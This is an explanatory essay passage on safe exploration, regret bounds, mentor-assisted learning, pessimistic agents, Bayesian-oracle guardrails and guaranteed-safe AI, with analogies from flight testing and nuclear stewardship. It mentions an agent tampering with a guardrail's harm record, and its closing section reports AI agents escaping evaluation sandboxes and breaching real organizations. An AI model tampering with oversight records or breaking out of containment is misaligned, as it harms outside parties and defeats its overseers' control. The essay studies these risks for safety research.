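The explorer without a safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. An explorer that required a 98% chance of return but calculated it from the averaged model did just as badly. Caution therefore helped the rover learn here, up to a point. But a 2% risk is large for a machine that nobody can rescue, and such risks can add up because the rover makes a new plan after every step. The method found no way to explore this terrain with a guaranteed return.

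*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines the two ideas. Its algorithm certifies new states gradually, as SafeOpt does, and also requires that the robot can get back from them.

### A growing region of stability

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) applies gradual expansion to a loop that learns a world model. It defines safety using the region of attraction, the set of states from which a given policy always brings the system back to its target. For a robot that balances a pole, this is the range of angles and speeds from which the controller can bring the pole upright.

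To prove that a region is safe, the learner uses a Lyapunov function $v$, an energy-like quantity. If every step from any state where $v$ is below a certain level reduces $v$ further, the system can't leave that region and must end up at the target. The learner doesn't know exactly where a step leads, so it uses the highest value of $v$ that its model's error margins allow for the next state. It checks a grid of states and requires $v$ to fall by enough at each one to guarantee that it also falls at the states in between.

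1. Improve the policy and find the largest region in which even the worst plausible step reduces $v$.
2. List the states and actions whose worst plausible result still lies inside this region.
3. Choose the one whose result is most uncertain, drive the system there with the current policy and try the action.
4. Add the result to the model's data and start again.

The current policy can bring the system back from wherever the test ends. Under the paper's assumptions, there is a high probability that no test leaves the true safe region. After a finite number of tests, the learner has also certified at least as much as a learner that started from the same safe set and could measure the system's behaviour inside it to a chosen accuracy.

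Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright, with a motor too weak to bring it back up beyond a certain angle. The initial model assumed too low a mass and no friction, so the first policy was safe only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the region proven safe was much larger, the policy performed far better and the pendulum had not fallen once. The experiment used narrower error margins than the theorem requires. The narrower margins hold with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states together.

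The grid limits the method to small systems. A pendulum's state is an angle and a speed, so 100 values of each give 10,000 grid points. Ross and Bagnell's simulated helicopter has 21 state variables, which would give 10⁴² points. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) uses no grid and reduces the number of tests by collecting data only near the border of the region from which the system can return.

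### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about safety

To keep optimism from leading to destructive tests, newer algorithms count the model's uncertainty both in favour of a plan and against it. In *ActSafe*, As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) call a policy safe only if it, or a policy close enough to it, keeps the expected penalty for unsafe behaviour below a limit in the worst model that the data allow. Among the safe policies, the algorithm first runs those with the most uncertain outcomes. Once the safe set is large enough, it switches to maximizing reward. The researchers prove that an idealized version stays safe throughout. For the practical version, which learned from camera images, they make the weaker claim that it had significantly fewer violations than competing methods.

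*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that explores and earns reward at the same time. It needs a cautious policy that is known to be safe. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the run to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then handing over to the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost of 6 so far, the robot may take an action with an estimate of 3 but not one with an estimate of 5.

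The new policy trains inside the world model. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the new policy then receives only a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would get from there. This trains the new policy to find routes that yield more reward without triggering the handover. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which leads it to gather data that narrows the error margins and makes handovers less frequent.

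Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, starting from policies trained with the wrong dynamics. The highest cost recorded during learning stayed within the budget in all five, as well as in a task with camera images and in one that started from a policy trained on recorded data. They also tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to steer around three tyres, repeating the experiment with five random seeds. SOOPER roughly doubled the starting policy's reward, and the cost stayed within the budget throughout.

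Accidents could have happened despite that record of no violations, because the budget only limits the average cost per run. If each collision costs 1 and the budget is 5, a policy that collides five times in every run satisfies it. So does a policy with a 10% chance per run of a disaster that costs 50. Wendl and colleagues leave guarantees about particular dangerous states to future work. Their safety proof also assumes reliable error margins. In practice, they estimate these from the disagreement between several neural networks, a method they found reliable in these tasks.

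### How test pilots extend the flight envelope

Aircraft test teams also work in steps when they extend the flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which an aircraft may fly. One danger at high speed is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy a wing within seconds. At lower speeds, vibrations die out by themselves, and engineers use how quickly they do so, called damping, as the safety margin.

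Before each test, the engineers use a model to predict the damping, or how quickly vibrations fade, at a slightly higher speed. The pilot flies at that speed, the crew makes the structure vibrate briefly, and sensors record the damping. If the result matches the prediction, the next test can go a little faster; otherwise, the team corrects the model first.

Suppose the model predicts 4.5% damping at 320 knots and 4.0% at 340, but test flights measure 4.4% and 3.2%. Continuing the model's trend puts flutter at 500 knots, while continuing the measured trend puts it at about 393. Flights no faster than 340 knots have therefore shown that a plan to fly at 450, which was safe according to the model, is an exploit.

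Unlike SafeOpt, the test team has no proven limit on how fast the damping can fall. It relies on the trend, the model and the pilot's ability to slow down in time. This can fail because in some aircraft the damping drops sharply over a small range of speeds.

### What small steps cannot reach

All these methods need a safe starting point, and someone has to establish that it is safe by other means. The race car's first policy came from a simulator, so its safety depended on a correct estimate of how far that simulator could be from reality.

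They also need a valid limit on how fast outcomes can change. Suppose the machine's margin falls by 0.3 per unit up to setting 12, then by 1 per unit. The first two tests give the same results as before, so the engineer moves on to 12.8, where the margin is −0.4 and the machine breaks. Past measurements can't rule this out because they show only how steep the curve has been so far. Assuming a higher limit gives more protection but requires more tests. To get within 0.04 of the breaking point in the original example, the engineer needs 5 tests with a limit of 0.5 per unit and 72 with a limit of 5.

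Even a correct limit may not help much when there are many controls. The number of rounds in SafeOpt's guarantee grows at least in proportion to the number of settings SafeOpt can reach. A machine with 20 dials and ten positions on each has 10²⁰ settings. An optimizer's proposal may differ from the tested settings on every dial, so reaching it in small steps can take many tests.

Some safe settings remain out of reach however many tests the team runs. If settings from 14 to 16 destroy the machine but 18 is safe and gives the highest output, the team can never certify 18 under the rule. Sui and colleagues therefore promise only to find the best setting reachable from the starting point, and *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) has the same goal. The team could skip to 18 if it trusted the model's prediction there, but optimizers exploit this kind of prediction. A second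 control sometimes makes 18 reachable, for example if a lower temperature makes settings 14 to 16 safe.

Gradual testing also depends on a measurement that changes before the failure. If a driver takes increasingly heavy loads over a wooden bridge and notes only whether it held, each crossing looks as safe as the last until the bridge breaks. A gauge that shows how far the beams bend would give a warning. Some failures have no measurable warning sign. A program that stores a count as a signed 16-bit integer may handle 32,767 items correctly and fail at 32,768. If the world model leaves out this limit, an optimizer may choose a plan with 40,000 items, and trials with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 items will all match the model's predictions.

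Some plans can't be tried on a small scale first. A rocket stage either separates or stays attached, and a trading strategy that depends on surprise may stop working after the first small trade. Testing the individual parts can still reveal errors in the model, but not what will happen when the whole plan first runs.

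## What if testing the exploit could itself be the catastrophe?

Suppose a company designs a bacterium that eats plastic waste in the sea. The company's world model predicts that the bacterium won't attack fishing nets or undersea cable insulation, and will die out once the waste is gone. An optimizer picked this design from millions of candidates because the model rated it highest, so it may be an exploit. Laboratory tests can check parts of the prediction, but only a release would show what happens in the open sea. Starting with a small release doesn't help, because bacteria multiply and nobody could remove them all.

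In such a case, the model certifies a plan as safe, but the plan may be an exploit, and the only way to find out is to run it.

| | The plan is safe | The plan is an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| The company runs it | It gains the benefit and confirms the prediction | Catastrophe, and the correction comes too late |
| The company doesn't run it | It loses the benefit | It avoids the catastrophe |

A company that never runs the plan never finds out which column it was in.

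Suppose a successful release has a value of 1 and a catastrophe has a value of −10,000. The release is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is below about one in 10,000. The model's estimate of this probability is zero, but the model may be wrong. If one in 100 of its earlier certificates for harmless plans turned out to be false, the company has little reason to believe the risk is far below 1%. A more precise calculation inside the model would not change this, because nearly all of the risk comes from errors in the model.

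### What averages and clean records leave out

Most guarantees for correction loops limit only total or average regret. For example, a limit of 100 on total regret over 10,000 rounds allows a single event with a regret of 100.

Shrinking the average regret towards zero doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a learner runs for $T$ rounds with a $1/\sqrt T$ chance of catastrophe in each. The risk per round tends to zero as $T$ grows, but with 10,000 rounds it is 1% per round, and the chance of surviving them all is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore set the stricter goal of making the learner's total excess risk over all rounds tend to zero.

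A clean safety record is weak evidence when the tolerable risk is tiny. If the true failure rate is one in a million, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-10^{-6})^n$. This falls to 5% after about 3 million trials, so ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes about that many trials without a failure. At one hour per trial, that is about 342 years. The calculation assumes that future plans resemble the tested ones, but an optimizer keeps proposing new plans.

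### Learners that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that no exploration strategy lets a learner avoid the dangerous tests and still find the best policy if the learner has to succeed in every environment a computer could simulate.

Asymptotic optimality is a modest standard of success. It requires that, in any such environment, an agent eventually does as well as possible from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, since nothing better is possible from inside it. Limits on regret are much stricter because they compare the agent with a policy that never fell into the trap.

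An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has jumped off a ledge 50 times, gained nothing and decided to stop. Some computable environment would have looked exactly the same so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st jump. An agent that never jumps again would fail in that environment, so it can't be asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after every later attempt, and to any other behaviour that a computer program could describe.

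If one of these behaviours has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 attempts. In the long run, the agent is certain either to destroy itself or to become what Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated, meaning that it loses every opportunity to destroy itself. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. The theorem covers several known agent designs, including a form of posterior sampling.

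The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and it applies only to agents that insist on exploring every possibility. An agent that weighs the chance of a gain against the loss can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never give a reward. The uncertain action is worth trying at first. If it still gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward has fallen to 1 in 103. With a discount factor of 0.9, another try would then bring at most 0.455 on average, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent stops trying. It accepts that it may be missing a larger reward, much as one of the researchers did as a child when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but didn't try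 it.

### Asking a mentor

If the learner can't find out safely by itself, it can ask someone. In the model that Plaut, Zhu and Russell use, the learner sees a situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. If $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened yet, the chance of surviving all $T$ rounds is

$$\mu_1\times\mu_2\times\dots\times\mu_T.$$

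The learner never observes these probabilities. It can still reuse the mentor's advice in similar situations, because the paper assumes that using the mentor's action from a situation at distance $d$ changes the risk by at most $L\,d$, for some constant $L$.

Without further assumptions, a learner that asks its mentor for advice in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and advice about one section gives no information about the others.

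Suppose $L$ is 1 and there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the sections never get a question, so the learner has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. But the learner takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. Knowing all the situations in advance wouldn't help it.

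The result changes if the mentor follows a rule that is simple enough to learn. Suppose the rule is to open a valve once the pressure reaches a certain level, and there are 1,001 possible levels. A learner that hears the right answer after each decision, and always follows the majority of the rules still possible, makes at most nine mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. The Littlestone dimension of a class of rules is the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes in the worst case. Plaut and colleagues prove that if this number is finite, both the total excess risk and the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor a question can tend to zero. The same holds for some classes where it is infinite, as long as nobody can pick the exact situations to trick the learner.

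The algorithm keeps a weight for each possible rule. It asks the mentor at random times and uses the answers to update the weights, so that it makes few mistakes. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which it saw the mentor take the action it is about to take, which keeps the risk of each remaining mistake small.

### When the learner can't start again

That guarantee covers only avoiding catastrophe. The learner might still be useless, or get stuck in a poor position. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to rewards in environments where actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the learner.

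A choice between two doors illustrates the difficulty. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. A learner on its own can do no better than guess, but a learner with a mentor can ask which door to take.

The paper compares the learner with a mentor who starts from the same state but acts in a separate run. If the mentor would have gone to the good place and the learner went to the bad one, the learner's regret grows in every later round. The proof divides this regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor and the loss from taking worse actions in those states. An algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe keeps both losses small. The average regret therefore tends to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question.

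This happens slowly when a situation has many dimensions. By the theorem's formula, the share of rounds with a question shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. The table leaves out all other factors.

| Dimensions | Questions in the first million rounds | Rounds until questions fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 21, as in the simulated helicopter | 73% | 10⁸⁸ |

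The learner would need so many questions because it starts with no knowledge and has to cover the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues suggest that recorded data could reduce the number considerably. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is.

### Who has experience of something nobody has done?

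All these guarantees compare the learner with its mentor, so if the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, the learner may too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think it is better to avoid a high-stakes application altogether if no reliable mentor exists.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the mentor could be a pilot for flying, a surgeon for surgery, or a program that people already trust. Their agent, Mentee, asks its mentor more often when it expects to learn more from the answer. It eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks tends to zero.

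Nobody has released the plastic-eating bacterium, so nobody can play this role for it. A marine biologist could say that she wouldn't release it, and the learner would then follow her in choosing a familiar alternative, such as collecting the waste with nets, which is safe as long as the nets are. But neither her refusal nor her approval would show whether the release is safe, since she too would be relying on a model.

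It therefore matters whether the mentor chooses actions or only vetoes them. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated for them to think of, even though they wouldn't recognize it as dangerous if they saw it. A mentor who chooses the actions would then keep the learner safe, while one who checks an optimizer's proposals might approve the sequence. An exploit of a complex world model could easily be such a sequence.

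### Declining to act

A learner without a mentor may still be able to do nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that can either abstain, which always gives zero reward, or follow an existing policy, which gives at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its reward can fall by at most $L$ for each unit of distance from that situation.

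Many ordinary exploration algorithms begin by trying every option once. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite, this single trial can have an infinite expected loss.

Their algorithm draws a boundary at a distance of $\ln T$ from the familiar situation and always abstains beyond it. For a million rounds, $\ln T$ is 13.8, so if $L$ is 1, a trial inside the boundary can lose at most about 14 points. The algorithm divides the space inside into small boxes and follows the policy in each box until the results show that the policy loses reward there. The average regret tends to zero if the situations come independently from a fixed distribution.

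The algorithm thus explores only where it can establish that a failure would be tolerable, and the guarantee holds only if $L$ is known. If every situation is far from the familiar one, the algorithm never acts, and Liaw and Plaut prove that no other algorithm can reliably do well in that case either. They also acknowledge that no loss in their model is irreparable, because a long enough run can make up for any fixed loss. A run of a million rounds could make up for a loss of 14 points, but not for a failure that ended the run.

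Abstaining also has to be possible. The company can leave its bacterium in the laboratory, but an autopilot has no way to stop the plane in mid-air when it can't determine what to do.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replace the optimism of R-max with pessimism. Their agent assigns a probability to each of many world models and updates these probabilities as it makes observations. In each round, it takes the most probable models until they cover a share $\beta$ of the total probability, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case return across these models. It lets a mentor choose the action if every policy could lead to zero reward from then on, or if the mentor's policy seems much better.

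The safety proof turns the main difficulty into an advantage. Let $E$ be some event that has never happened, such as the release of the bacterium. Alongside the true model, the agent considers another that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, no observation can favour one of these models over the other. The pessimistic agent therefore keeps taking the second one seriously and avoids causing $E$. The probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

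$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where $w$ is the true model's initial probability and $c$ is the second model's initial probability divided by $w$. If $w$ and $c$ are both 0.01, the agent needs a $\beta$ of 0.999999 for a 99% guarantee.

Nobody has to define catastrophe or be able to recognize one. But the argument also applies to good events, so the agent probably won't cause an unprecedented success either unless the mentor does so first. It can still do better than the mentor with familiar actions. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, and the agent learns to prefer the better one. Cohen and Hutter don't offer a practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, because the calculation is feasible only for very simple classes of models.

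### A guardrail that can refuse

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a guardrail, a program that checks each action another system proposes. The guardrail calculates the probability of harm under every plausible theory of the world and refuses the action if the highest probability exceeds a limit.

Suppose there are three theories with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The first two predict no harm from an action, and the third predicts an 80% chance of harm. The weighted average is a 0.8% chance of harm, so a guardrail that refuses actions when this average is above 1% would allow the action, while one that applies the same limit to the highest of the three predictions would refuse it.

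The guardrail's decision then depends on which theories count as plausible. In the paper, a theory counts if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all likelier theories. With an $\alpha$ of 5%, the third theory is excluded and the guardrail allows the action, but with an $\alpha$ of 0.5%, the theory is included. If $\alpha$ is smaller than the true theory's initial probability times the permitted chance of error, the guardrail probably never underestimates the risk.

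The researchers tested this on a machine with ten levers that explodes if a single payoff is too high, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. They started with 1,024 equally likely theories about the levers and ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked a pull, and the machine often exploded. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every pull, so there were few explosions but also little reward. A safety guarantee with 95% confidence would require an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, which in this experiment would mean blocking almost every pull.

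The risk limit for each action also has to account for how many actions follow. Even a guardrail given the true risks allowed many explosions when its limit was 10%. If the machine has a 10% chance of exploding on every pull, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 93%.

The guardrail's estimate of harm is a model that an optimizer can exploit. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems, especially if a neural network makes the estimate. They have a partial answer for an agent that tampers with the record of harm. While the record is accurate, the data fit the theory that harm has occurred and the theory that someone has recorded it equally well, so a cautious enough guardrail keeps both. If the theory that harm has occurred counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can refuse the first attempt to tamper.

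Both methods also need the true model to be among the candidates. If every plausible model leaves out the same effect, as when several simulators share an error, even the most pessimistic one leaves it out.

### Can a model err on the safe side?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes requiring a quantified safety guarantee before an AI system acts. The proposal combines a world model, a specification of unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether a plan keeps the probability of those outcomes below a limit.

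The model can be inaccurate in some details as long as it is conservative, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and possibly more. The simplified models in counterexample-guided abstraction refinement are conservative in this way. A conservative model of the bacterium could, for example, allow for any mutation rate up to ten times the highest on record. If none of these rates leads to damage, we don't need to know the true rate.

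Andrew Dickson doubts that formal verification can work for the most serious threats. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), he argues that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world, and that biology and human behaviour are too complex to reduce to precise enough rules. He adds that even with good rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions completely enough.

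Supporters reply that a conservative model can use wide ranges for values that haven't been measured, and that an AI system can be restricted to tasks whose effects people understand. A power grid controller could have access only to certain switches, so the model would need to describe the grid but not the whole economy. Sensors can also be used to check the model's predictions against events, with control passing to a simpler, trusted system if they disagree.

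These replies are convincing for a closed system with well-understood parts and a safe state to return to, but much weaker for the bacterium. A more conservative model certifies fewer plans, and one that allowed for every conceivable mutation would never certify a release. A model that allows for only some mutations relies on the empirical claim that the others won't happen, and an optimizer will favour designs for which that claim is wrong. Monitoring can detect the error only after the release. Bengio, who also worked on the 2024 proposal, and his colleagues call it an open question whether the programme can succeed.

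In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished low-stakes settings from high-stakes ones. In a low-stakes setting, a few decisions can't matter much, so overseers can let a system make mistakes, notice them and retrain it before the damage accumulates, as in the correction loop. In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can do irreversible harm, so retraining afterwards isn't enough. Developers can sometimes turn high stakes into low ones by limiting what each decision can affect. The grid operator could do this by letting the controller run only one district, provided a failure there can't spread.

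ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, put the guaranteed-safe approach into practice with its Safeguarded AI programme. In 2024 it announced a budget of £59 million, with Dalrymple as programme director. The original plan included a new organization that would train AI systems to build formal models and propose plans with proofs. ARIA dropped that part in late 2025 because general-purpose AI models were improving so quickly, and shifted its effort towards tools for writing specifications and checking proofs. Better tools would make proofs easier to produce and check, but Dickson's objection that the model behind a proof may be wrong would still apply.

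### Nuclear weapons without full tests

For decades, the United States has judged a dangerous system, its nuclear weapons, without running it. It stopped full nuclear tests in 1992, after more than 1,000, and has since relied on a programme called stockpile stewardship to find out whether its ageing weapons would still work. Scientists simulate explosions on supercomputers and check parts of the simulations in partial experiments. In a subcritical experiment, for example, they use ordinary explosives to compress an amount of plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction. Each year, the directors of the weapons laboratories report to the president on the weapons' condition and whether a full test is necessary.

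The laboratories compare each safety or performance margin with its uncertainty. Suppose the first stage of a weapon must release 5 units of energy to ignite the second, and the simulation predicts 8, give or take 1. The margin of 3 is three times the uncertainty. If ageing reduced the prediction to 6, the margin would equal the uncertainty, and the laboratories would have reason to repair the weapon or study it more closely.

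This shows that simulations and partial experiments can support high-stakes decisions for decades, but the conditions are unusually favourable. The simulations must reproduce the results of many past full tests, and the laboratories try to keep the weapons close to designs that worked in them. An optimizer that searches a world model, by contrast, may propose something far from all past data. The parallel is also imperfect because a test under the Nevada desert would not itself have been the catastrophe, and the United States stopped testing mainly for political reasons.

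An earlier test came closer to catastrophe. In 1954, American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Measuring how lithium-7 reacts with fast neutrons in a laboratory could have revealed the error before the test, but nobody relying on the model had a reason to suspect that this reaction mattered.

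### Evaluations that escaped their test environment

AI companies face a version of this problem when they test how dangerous their systems are. They usually run these tests in environments that are supposed to be cut off from real targets. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that this isolation had failed. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. Both companies then paused some of their work.

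In each case, the testers predicted that the system couldn't reach anyone outside, and they learned they were wrong when the evaluation caused harm. The companies could correct the mistake and continue, which would not be possible after a catastrophe. Testers can first check the barriers with a simple program that only tries to connect to the outside. That would catch many configuration errors, but a capable agent may find a way out that the program never tried.
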